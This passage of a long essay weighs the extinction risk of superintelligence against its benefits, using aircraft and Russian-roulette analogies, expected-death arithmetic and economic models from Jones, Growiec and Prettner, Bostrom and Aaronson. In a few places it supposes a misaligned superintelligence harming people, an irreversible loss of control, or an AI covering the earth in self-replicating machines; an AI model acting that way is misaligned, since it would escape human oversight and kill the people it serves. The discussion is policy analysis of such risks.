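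Critics can now fix this problem by quoting Hubinger, who does work for a company that builds AI, but he is one man, and the slogan referred to half a profession. In Axios' version, the head of safety is talking about the *next* generation of aircraft, which fits Hubinger's worry about future systems. A passenger who heard this could reasonably stay on the current plane but ask why the company was building the next one.

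The odds are also based on different evidence. Barnett counted 153 passenger deaths over five years in the two groups of countries with the better safety records, which at one in 80 million implies about 12 billion boardings. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, and Shendruk (2026) rejects the 10 percent figure for that reason in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. A developer could add that it is fairer to compare a new technology with a prototype aircraft than with an airliner that has decades of flying behind it.

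The prototype comparison doesn't help the developer's case much, though, because only a test crew is on board when a new design first flies, and the maker sells no tickets until the tests are over.

Holt's answer works only because passengers can refuse to board. Nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe, which would kill people who want nothing to do with AI along with the enthusiasts. This strengthens the critics' case on practical as well as moral grounds. An airline that lost one flight in ten would soon have no customers, but cancelling a chatbot subscription leaves a person's extinction risk unchanged, so the danger gives customers no selfish reason to leave. Gioino cites a poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even as use keeps climbing. AI companies therefore largely lack the customer pressure that makes airlines careful, and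 somebody else would have to supply it.

The value of the trip is a point in the developers' favour. Most flights are worth a few hundred dollars to the passenger, who can refuse an unsafe one and take the next. If AI could cure diseases that are killing people now, refusing to board would mean losing far more. Even a 10 percent risk of a crash might be worth taking on the last plane out of a burning city. So "nobody would board that plane" is true of ordinary planes, but that doesn't settle the question for AI. This reply depends on there being no later flight, however. If developers could build the same system more safely in 20 years, the passengers would lose only the benefits it would have brought while they waited.

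The aircraft analogy differs from Russian roulette mainly in allowing for a repair. Making Russian roulette safe means taking out the round, which ends the game. A dangerous aircraft can be repaired and still serve its purpose, and its builders know how to look for the fault. The burden of proof is on the maker, who has to show that the plane won't crash before it can fly. That requirement is much closer to what Russell wants than to a permanent ban, and someone who thinks the 10 percent figure is nonsense could still accept it. The difficulty, as with the reactor analogy, is that nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

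## Expected deaths and the figure of five percent of eight billion

A Russian roulette player stakes one life, while an AI catastrophe could take about eight billion. One way to compare the two is to count expected deaths: the number of people who would die, multiplied by the probability that they do. One pull of the trigger costs a sixth of an expected death. A 5 percent extinction risk costs 400 million:

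0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000

Five percent of eight billion is 400 million expected deaths, more than the population of the United States, and each percentage point of risk accounts for 80 million of them. The figure is an average over many imagined repeats of the gamble, not a predicted death toll, because each time either everyone dies or nobody dies from this danger.

Gowers uses the conversion to argue for safety research. He writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a drop from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. A relative cut of 0.1 percent in a 5 percent risk would save about 400,000 expected lives, which would still be remarkable for a new institute.

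In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent used the same conversion to criticise the risk assessment for a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Other physicists had argued that the collider had less than a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth, and they called this limit "safe and stringent". With six billion people alive at the time, the limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, though the true risk may well have been zero. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. By the same test, a 1 percent extinction risk from AI is like a product that is certain to kill 80 million people.

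People tolerate some activities that are certain to kill. Road traffic, for example, kills more than a million people a year, and people accept it because they need to get around. Kent's test therefore shows that a risk is serious, but not that it is unjustified. He accepts part of this objection, but replies that benefits can justify a risk but never make it negligible.

Newport's headline accuses Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people, but he doesn't multiply the deaths by their probability. Hubinger's "above 10 percent" implies more than 800 million expected deaths. Newport also writes that the company's staff believe they "likely" can't prevent the disaster, which goes further than Hubinger did. The expected number is horrifying enough, and it accounts for the odds.

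The expected death count is also only as reliable as the odds used to calculate it. Shendruk complains that a figure like 10 percent sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim, and multiplying it by the world's population makes it sound even more scientific. Turner's one in three gives about 2.7 billion expected deaths, while LeCun's estimate gives fewer than 800,000.

### What a year's delay costs

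Optimists can do the same arithmetic in the other direction. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which makes about 62 million a year. A 5 percent extinction risk therefore costs as many expected lives as 6.4 years of ordinary deaths:

170,000 × 365 = 62,050,000

400,000,000 ÷ 62,050,000 ≈ 6.4

Dividing a year's deaths by the world's population gives an exchange rate between delay and risk:

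62,050,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.78 percent

If superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, delaying it by a year would lose as many lives as adding 0.78 percentage points of extinction risk. The delay would save lives on balance only if the extra safety work reduced the risk by more than that. If the risk starts at 5 percent, a delay of more than 6.4 years could not save lives on balance, even if it eliminated the risk. Gowers's eight million lives equal about 47 days of ordinary deaths, so a safety project that achieved his 0.1-point reduction but delayed superintelligence by two months would lose more lives than it saved. Research that causes no delay would not lose lives in this way.

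This rate is very permissive by regulators' standards. To get superintelligence a year earlier, a person who follows it would accept an extinction risk nearly 800,000 times Russell's yearly limit.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case for faster AI development on the benefits to people alive today. He expects AI to bring billions of them faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. The exchange rate covers only the medical benefits.

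It also assumes that successful AI would immediately stop all deaths, including those from car crashes and wars. The timing matters less than it seems to, because even if cures always arrived ten years after superintelligence, a year's delay would still postpone them by a year and result in roughly a year's additional deaths. The share of deaths prevented matters much more. If AI prevented half of ordinary deaths, the rate would fall to 0.39 percentage points, and if it prevented a tenth, to 0.08.

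The rate also falls if medicine improves during the wait. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. But he accepts that if people became confident that an anti-ageing therapy would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A ban on training larger general systems would therefore lead to fewer deaths if it exempted medical AI.

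### Years of life instead of deaths

Counting deaths treats the deaths of a 95-year-old man and a five-year-old girl as equal losses. That may be right as a matter of dignity, but it is odd in an argument about medicine, which can only postpone death. Counting years of life lost instead changes both sides of the exchange.

Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. Extinction would take those years from everyone, and any years that successful AI would have added. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old or ill and have little time left without AI, so delay takes from them only the years that AI would have added. The table makes this comparison for three possible prizes. The largest is Bostrom's own assumption, a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which people would have if their yearly chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

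| What successful AI gives each person | Life-years lost through a year's delay | Life-years lost per percentage point of extinction risk | Risk equal to a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 extra years | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 0.16 points |
| 20 extra years | 1.2 billion | 4.8 billion | 0.26 points |
| A life of about 1,400 years | 87 billion | 112 billion | 0.78 points |

With an enormous prize, the exchange rate is the same as for deaths, because a woman of 90 who dies just before the cure loses practically as many years as a child who dies in an AI catastrophe. With a modest prize, it falls to a third or less, and safety work has to achieve much less to justify a year's wait. The optimists' 0.78 points therefore depends on AI more or less abolishing ageing. Curing several major diseases would not be enough. (Whether a prize that large would justify the launch itself is a different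 calculation, which belongs with Bostrom's surgery comparison.)

A long life may also be worth less than its length suggests. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, though someone who counted only expected years would be indifferent. He models this by giving each additional year slightly less value than the one before. With a parameter he takes from health economics, a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, instead of 35 times. The model covers a person's attitude to risking their own lifespan and doesn't address whether many deaths are worse when they happen together.

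### Whether the gamble is as bad as 400 million certain deaths

Treating a 5 percent chance of eight billion deaths as equivalent to 400 million certain deaths assumes risk neutrality, which means that twice as many deaths are exactly twice as bad. A good argument for this assumption is that a person's death is no worse for them when others die too, and that a government that always minimises expected deaths will lose the fewest people over many decisions. The second point fails for extinction, because there would be no further decisions over which the losses could average out.

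Someone averse to catastrophe holds that eight billion deaths are more than 20 times as bad as 400 million. If badness rises with the square of the number of deaths, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is as bad as 1.8 billion certain deaths. If badness rises with the square root instead, each additional death adds less badness than the one before, and the same gamble is only as bad as 20 million certain deaths. Economists call the second attitude risk-prone.

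Kent thinks that rational people are normally risk-averse, as they are when they buy insurance, so multiplying a catastrophe's probability by its death toll gives only a lower bound on how bad the risk is. But a strongly risk-averse ruler who followed the square rule, which measures harm by the square of the number of deaths, would kill a billion people to remove a 5 percent risk of extinction. Few critics of the developers would accept that, so they should not rely on strong risk aversion.

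Keeney (1980) proved that a preference for spreading risk fairly conflicts with an aversion to catastrophe. He considered planners who prefer to spread a risk evenly over the population when everything else is equal, and showed that they must be risk-prone if they judge outcomes by the number of deaths.

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict with three buildings in an earthquake zone, where the city can afford to protect only two. If it protects two fully, the third will certainly collapse, which is hard on the people inside but limits the loss to one building. If it divides the money equally, each building has a one in three chance of collapsing. Assuming the collapses are independent, there is a 30 percent chance that all three stand and a 4 percent chance that all three fall. Both plans average one collapse, but the equal division,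 which is fairer, has a wider spread of outcomes. A planner who always prefers the fair plan therefore accepts a chance of losing all three buildings in return for a chance of losing none.

This might seem to help the developers, since an AI catastrophe would be perfectly fair in Keeney's sense. Everyone faces the same 5 percent. But there are three ways to arrange 400 million expected deaths:

- A government picks 400 million people, and they die.
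- Everyone draws a separate lot with a 5 percent chance of death. The total will almost certainly be within 100,000 of 400 million.
- Everyone shares one lot. There is a 95 percent chance that nobody dies and a 5 percent chance that everybody does.

Fairness counts against picking victims, but it gives no reason to prefer one draw for everyone to separate draws, because each person's risk is the same either way. The only difference is whether anyone is left afterwards. Keeney's planner, who looks only at the number of deaths, would still have to prefer the single draw, which suggests that a formula based on that number alone cannot capture fairness. Blanchet and colleagues mention earlier work in which the conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe could disappear once individual risks were allowed to depend on one another, as they do almost completely with AI.

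Ordinary people seem to lean towards avoiding catastrophe. A reply to Keeney with the same main title, *Equity and Public Risk*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population with separate risks to each member that add up to one expected death. In a large population, separate risks give about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more people do. Most participants showed aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equal risks. However, the "catastrophe" in this comparison was two or three deaths, which is far smaller than extinction.

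The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that extinction differs in kind from other disasters. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he considered the step from 99 to 100 percent much worse. With today's population of about eight billion, the first step would kill 7.92 billion people and the second another 80 million, so the second is 99 times smaller by death count. That count leaves out the possibility that survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

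Parfit was right that most people do not share his view of extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put questions of this kind to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that leaves enough survivors to recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. These results make it hard to present Parfit's view as common sense, though he meant it to correct common sense.

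People also do not rank dangers as multiplying five percent by eight billion might suggest. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent among American participants and 15 percent among Chinese participants. Yet most participants did not think preventing extinction should come before every other problem. When asked how likely extinction would have to be for it to come first, they gave a median answer of around 30 percent.

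This is defensible at a 5 percent risk, though it may look like a failure to multiply. Spread over the rest of the century, 400 million expected deaths come to between five and six million a year, less than a tenth of ordinary deaths. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent risk within ten years leads to a different ranking, because it comes to 80 million expected deaths a year, more than all ordinary causes of death combined.

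### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that the calculation is a case of Pascal's mugging. This thought experiment is named after Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. Pascal does not believe it, but the stranger keeps raising the offer until even a one in a trillion chance of honesty makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. This reasoning is clearly flawed, and the objection is that critics of AI make the same mistake when they multiply a small probability by the number of people on earth.

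But a few percent is not a tiny probability in this sense. Five percent is the chance of rolling a one on a 20-sided die, and people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. In the mugging, Pascal has a reason to hand over his wallet only because the promised reward is so large. The argument about AI would still have force if only one life were at stake, because most people would refuse a 5 percent chance of their own death unless they got a great deal in return.

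The objection becomes more plausible as the probability shrinks. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on collider safety at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk limit by the world's population. One in 50 million is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, as Kent concedes, and people don't worry about that risk. The multiplication still seems sound if someone has good grounds for the number, but people rarely have good grounds for very small probabilities.

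The same problem can arise at 1 percent. If a critic says only that nobody can rule out 1 percent, and that this already means 80 million deaths, the argument uses the size of the stakes in place of evidence for the probability, much as the mugging does. A critic with a positive reason to expect a disaster is making a different argument, even if both give the same figure.

The objection also applies when most of the lives counted are future ones. Kent roughly estimates that 100 million billion (10¹⁷) people could live over the next billion years. On that estimate, cutting extinction risk by one part in a million billion is worth 100 lives, but no one can tell whether a given action cuts the risk by that much or raises it. The figure of 400 million excludes future people, so this version of the objection does not apply to it.

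A single researcher is in an intermediate position. If 1,000 mathematicians together achieved Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points, each would account for one in a million, or about 8,000 expected lives. One person's chance of deciding an election is also small, yet people don't usually consider voting a swindle. The argument depends on whether the whole group could realistically achieve the 0.1 points, which Gowers offers only as a hypothetical.

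Optimists can also fall for Pascal's mugging, in which a small chance of an enormous payoff dominates the decision. A one in 1,000 chance that superintelligence would let people live for a million years adds 1,000 years to everyone's expected lifespan, enough to outweigh any ordinary worry about dying early. Bostrom excludes such possibilities, including uploading minds to computers, from his model.

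## What prize could justify a few percent risk of death

In the simplest version of the question, one person plays Russian roulette for money. Nobody else is in danger, and the player can refuse.

Economists put a price on small risks of death. Suppose 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 for a job that adds a one in 100,000 chance of being killed. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people accept for small risks, and doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for that sum. American policymakers use a figure of around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who models long-run growth.

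At that price, a 5 percent risk should cost $500,000, and a turn at Russian roulette about $1.67 million:

0.05 × $10,000,000 = $500,000

The same multiplication puts the price of certain death at $10 million, which is absurd because a dead player can't spend it. The method fails well before that point. The workers' lives hardly change, and they will almost certainly live to enjoy the $100. As the risk grows, the payment must grow too, but each additional dollar means less to someone who already has plenty, and the player is less likely to live to spend the money.

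The amount people can pay to avoid a risk is limited by their wealth. Jones calculates that valuing a life at $10 million implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year of American output per person. Avoiding a 5 percent risk would cost $500,000, which most people don't have. During the Covid-19 pandemic, by his estimate, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, the same risk would have justified giving up more than 30 percent. Still, even much lower values per life justify a lot of spending on safety. In most of the scenarios in his model, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing.

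### Paying to take out a bullet

The economist Richard Zeckhauser devised a puzzle about someone who has to play Russian roulette but can pay to have one bullet removed. The revolver holds one bullet in the first case and four in the second. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported the puzzle in *Prospect Theory* (1979) and wrote that most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to go from four bullets to three.

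If money is useless to the dead, this is the wrong way round. Either payment cuts the chance of death by one sixth. But the player with one bullet will probably live anyway, and will then miss the money. The player with four bullets has a two in three chance of dying with the money unspent, so they give up less by paying. Each player should pay until life with less money, multiplied by the improved chance of having it, is worth no more than taking the original risk. That tells us how much of life's value must be left after paying:

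- One bullet: 5/6 ÷ 1 = 83 percent
- Four bullets: 2/6 ÷ 3/6 = 67 percent

The player with four bullets can sacrifice a third of life's value, and the player with one bullet only a sixth.

The blog post *Zeckhauser's roulette* discusses a variant in which the gun holds two bullets and the player pays to remove both. The answer is again 67 percent, so the player should pay exactly as much to remove both as to remove one of four. The blogger suggests that people resist this because they imagine dying as a "dumb cheapskate" who could have bought complete safety. In the four-bullet case they could still die after paying, so the regret is weaker.

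Zeckhauser's argument requires an artificial condition: the player has no heirs, and any remaining money disappears at death. Real workers in dangerous jobs leave wages and insurance to their families, but if AI killed everyone, no heirs would survive and the condition would hold exactly. The extra pay workers accept for a risk of death is therefore probably too low a price for an extinction risk of the same size, even before counting the deaths of their children.

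### The acceptance rule

The same reasoning applies to prizes. Let utility be a number for how good a life is, with death at zero. A player who maximises expected utility should accept a risk of death p only if

(1 − p) × utility after ≥ utility now

At a 5 percent risk of death, the player has a 95 percent chance of getting the better life, so that life has to be worth at least 5.3 percent more than the present one (1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053). A one-in-six risk of death requires a life worth at least 20 percent more.

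These improvements may be harder to deliver than they sound, because utility covers everything that makes being alive better than being dead, including friends, children and music, and money adds to only part of it. Someone who is already glad to be alive may struggle to imagine a salary that would make life a fifth better.

Turning utility into money takes two further assumptions. The first is how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption, meaning what a person spends on goods and services. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year, or about six times average American consumption of $40,000. The second assumption is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with the risk aversion coefficient, γ (gamma). When γ is 1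 (log utility), doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar. At γ = 2 it cuts the value to a quarter, and at γ = 3 to an eighth.

The table shows the multiple of today's consumption that a survivor would need for the gamble to break even. The figures are calculated from Jones's calibration and are not results from his paper.

| Risk of death | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
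|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 3.0 | no amount is enough |
| 1 in 6 | 3.3 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 1 in 3 | 20 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

At a 1 percent risk of death, the columns nearly agree, and multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life works well. At 5 percent, the required raise adds up over 40 years to about $590,000 under log utility, $740,000 at γ = 2 and $1 million at γ = 3, compared with $500,000 from multiplication. At one in six, multiplication gives $1.67 million, less than half the total required even under log utility.

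In the model, literally no amount of wealth can justify a one in six risk of death when γ is 2. Suppose a year of life today is worth 6. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, without limit. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, and all further wealth combined can add only another 0.5. The best possible year is therefore worth 7, but it would have to be worth 7.2 to justify a one in six risk. Economists call utility with a ceiling like this bounded. The highest risk that any fortune can justify is one in seven (14.3 percent) at γ = 2 and one in 13 (7.7 percent) at γ = 3.

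In Zeckhauser's Russian roulette problem, a player with γ = 2 should give up half of all future consumption to remove the only bullet, and two-thirds to remove one of four.

The table overstates the benefit of AI because it compares survivors with people today, and consumption would grow even without AI. At 2 percent a year, it would reach 1.46 times today's level in 19 years with no added risk of extinction, so a developer who promises that level is only offering to deliver it sooner. A fair calculation counts only the difference between the futures with and without AI, as Jones's paper does in its second model.

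### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones wanted to know when people should continue with AI and when they should stop. His findings surprised him, according to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where he is a senior fellow. The paper came out in 2023, and American Economic Review: Insights published it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In Jones's first model, people choose how long to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of ending the world. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and chose such fast growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

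Running the machine for another year adds a tenth of a year's consumption to every later year. It also creates a 1 percent risk of losing all those years. Since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the expected loss is 0.06 of a year's consumption for each later year. The gain is larger, so people start the machine. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten, when the expected loss equals the gain.

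| γ | Years of use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Under log utility, it is optimal to accept a one in three chance of extinction. The survivors would be richer than anyone in history, but a year of their lives would be worth 10 on a scale where a year of life today is worth 6. After accounting for the risk of extinction, the expected value rises only from 6 to 6.7. At γ = 2, taking the 4 percent risk raises expected value by about 1.4 percent. Both gains would disappear if the risk were somewhat higher than estimated.

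If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the loss from the first year rises to 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.10, and people should never switch the machine on. This is also true with log utility. Doubling the risk therefore changes the best choice from 40 years of use to none. Estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than a factor of two, so the model can't be used to decide whether to proceed. It is more useful for showing what an optimist has to believe to justify proceeding.

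The risk a person should accept also depends on income. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption and would run the machine even at a 2 percent yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption and would refuse even at 1 percent. Jones concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards, which implies that the heads of AI companies have less to gain from the prize than almost anyone.

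### More years instead of richer years

The second model in the paper is closer to a single pull of the trigger. People launch the AI once, with some probability (the launch risk) that it immediately kills everyone. Without the launch, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. A successful launch either raises growth to 10 percent or brings a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. It may also halve mortality, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

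Jones calculates the highest launch risk worth taking in each case:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite consumption, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 3, even infinite wealth is not worth a 3 percent risk. The limits are lower than one in seven at γ = 2 and one in 13 at γ = 3 because the model includes the growth that would come anyway. A society that keeps growing at 2 percent will get much of the way to the ceiling on utility. Including this growth halves the limit at γ = 2, from 14.3 to 7.1 percent, and cuts it to a third at γ = 3. Under log utility, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

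Longer life changes the answer because it avoids the ceiling. A life's total value depends on how good each year is and how many years there are. At γ = 2, wealth can improve a year by at most 17 percent, but a person who lives twice as long has twice as many of them. In the acceptance rule, doubling the value of life justifies a risk of up to one half:

(1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1

Jones's planner discounts future years, so the years added by longer life count for less. With this discounting, halving mortality would justify a 25 percent risk if consumption stayed constant. This is close to the 26.5 to 30.4 percent in the table, so nearly all of the high tolerance at γ = 2 or 3 comes from longevity rather than wealth. Bostrom's thresholds, which also rest on longer life, can be even higher.

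Developers who want to justify a few percent risk therefore have a much stronger case if they promise cures rather than riches. They also have to show that the cures need superintelligence. Jones assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1 percent a year forever. If ordinary medicine would lower it to 0.75 percent anyway, the 25 percent threshold falls to about 14 percent.

He also considers a future that counts for almost as much as the present. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2 and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3. It approaches zero as discounting disappears, because a finite improvement cannot make up for losing an endless future. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent.

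That last number is hard to take seriously as advice. It comes from dividing two small effective discount rates, 0.05 percent with AI and 0.55 percent without, so the future with AI counts for about 11 times as much. It also depends on births continuing at the same rate while fewer people die, which makes the population grow faster forever. Jones raises this concern himself and gives another example with a fixed number of births and fixed lifespans. There, doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, equivalent to three bullets in six chambers.

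### Why another model allows only 0.28 percent

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, is much more cautious. They consider transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people and, in their scenarios, take over the important decisions. They assume it would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and they discount the future at 3 percent a year. With a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, a planner acting for humanity should build it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent, or one loaded chamber in about 360. The limit falls to roughly one in 87,000 at γ = 2 and rises to about 45 percent under log utility.

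They also consider an AI that serves people well for a time and then certainly kills them. At γ = 1.5 the planner accepts this only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. This is equivalent to the earlier result, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after year 196 carries only about 0.28 percent of the total weight, so the planner gives up the same small share of the future. If the danger keeps rising as people get richer, the planner never builds the AI.

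At γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 percent risk and theirs less than 0.001 percent. The gap arises mainly because the models assume different values for being alive. Their different discount rates explain very little of it.

Jones fits the value of life to the pay people accept for dangerous work. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility at zero for someone at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their thresholds imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 times this minimum. For an average American who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People who valued their lives that highly would not accept $100 for a one in 100,000 risk of death.

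If subsistence costs a more plausible $2,500 a year, a year of life is worth six years' consumption at γ = 1.5, as in Jones's calibration, and the limit rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Fitting the model to the same value of life at γ = 2 gives a limit of about 8 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore a poor one for critics to quote. Their broader conclusion holds up better, because a planner with bounded utility should still refuse a one-in-six risk for wealth alone.

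Growiec and Prettner also ask what people should pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI. Even under log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it seems because consumption in that future grows by 30 percent a year, which would make up the loss in about seven years. This suggests that a society about to become extremely rich should be willing to wait a few years for safety.

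All these calculations take the risk as given and test whether the prize is large enough to justify it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) instead examines how much value would be lost by lowering the risk. In his scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of control. He takes that figure from forecasters at the AI Futures Project. A policy of putting safety research first cuts the chance to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would get from AI services over five years. This result assumes that safety research is productive enough, which nobody has measured.

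Gan reports risk and lost services separately without converting one into the other, but here the conversion hardly requires a precise value of life. If losing control is as bad as dying, the policy raises the chance of a good outcome from 25 to 92 percent, and by the acceptance rule it would be worth adopting even if it made life afterwards 70 percent worse. If a developer shows that the prize justifies the gamble, that establishes only that gambling is better than refusing, and a slower route to the same prize may be better than both.

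### The Faust parameter

Besides money and long life, another possible prize is knowledge. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, that curiosity and wonder were central to why he wanted AI research to continue. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

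He hoped for answers including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), the true quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang, and why there is anything at all. He added that he would not want the answers if everyone were wiped out immediately afterwards.

By the acceptance rule, a 2 percent risk is worth taking if the answers make life about 2 percent better. On Jones's calibration, that equals 13 or 14 percent more consumption, or between six and seven years of ordinary growth. That is a fairly modest value to put on knowing everything, and it doesn't seem crazy for a scientist. But Aaronson was choosing a risk for everyone. Across eight billion people, a 2 percent risk means 160 million expected deaths, and many people would presumably not give up even a month's wages for a theory of quantum gravity.

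As with economic growth, the prize should include only answers that mathematicians and physicists would not find without superintelligence.

Some readers took the 0.02 for an estimate of the danger. About two weeks later, Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, pointed out that he had named a price and had not said how likely a catastrophe was. He then gave a separate estimate, which also came to around 2 percent, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought it at least about as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". An estimate equal to his maximum price would leave him with no margin if the answers were the only prize. The chance of being saved from other disasters gives him a further reason to proceed. (The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the Faust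 parameter with an argument about betting, which matters most when there are many rounds.)

By 2025 Aaronson wanted more restraint. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that he was not nearly as confident of doom as they were. In particular, he doubted that an AI could cover the earth in self-replicating machines within hours or days without hitting practical bottlenecks. But he was now fully convinced that governments need to be more cautious about AI and that citizens should press them if they are not. He said it would have been better to reach this position earlier.

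This doesn't necessarily mean he now cares less about the answers. A person whose limit stays at a 2 percent risk of death should go ahead if he estimates the risk at 1 percent and stop if he estimates it at 3 percent.

### Refusing at any price

Many people would reject the idea that a prize could justify the risk. They would not play Russian roulette for any sum, and they don't think a more careful calculation would change their minds.

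The usual reply is that everybody trades small risks of death for money or convenience. People drive to better-paid jobs, buy cheaper cars with fewer safety features and cross busy roads to get lunch. Aaronson mentions the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Someone could coherently put survival above everything else, but they would have to spend every spare dollar on reducing risk and hardly leave the house, and almost nobody lives that way.

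The reply works against people who claim they would never accept any risk of death for money, but not against someone who accepts small risks and refuses large ones. At γ = 2, the same person can accept $100 for a one in 100,000 chance of death and refuse any amount of money for a one in six chance. Both choices follow from the same preferences, because $100 is still useful to them and the billionth dollar is not.

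Whether a 5 percent risk counts as large in this sense depends on γ. On Jones's figures, if growth without AI is 2 percent a year, anyone with a γ above about 2.3 should refuse a 5 percent launch risk even for infinite wealth. That is somewhat more risk-averse than the 0.7 to 2 range that Growiec and Prettner consider reasonable, but it isn't eccentric. The same person should still accept the 5 percent risk if a successful launch would double their lifespan. To refuse that offer too, they would need a reason other than the declining value of money.

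## Deaths that happen anyway and the surgery comparison

Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays about as safe as before. Bostrom's main objection to the analogy is that humanity doesn't have this option, because people who refuse superintelligence will still die of ageing and disease. In a working paper published in February 2026, he argues that Hunt, Yampolskiy and Russell picked the wrong analogy, and he develops the surgery comparison instead.

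Bostrom's paper surprised people who knew his earlier work, much of which urged humanity to guard against extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who ranks Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own view of AI, calls the paper a bit of a shock in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He finds its conclusions reckless.

### The patient, the disease and the operation

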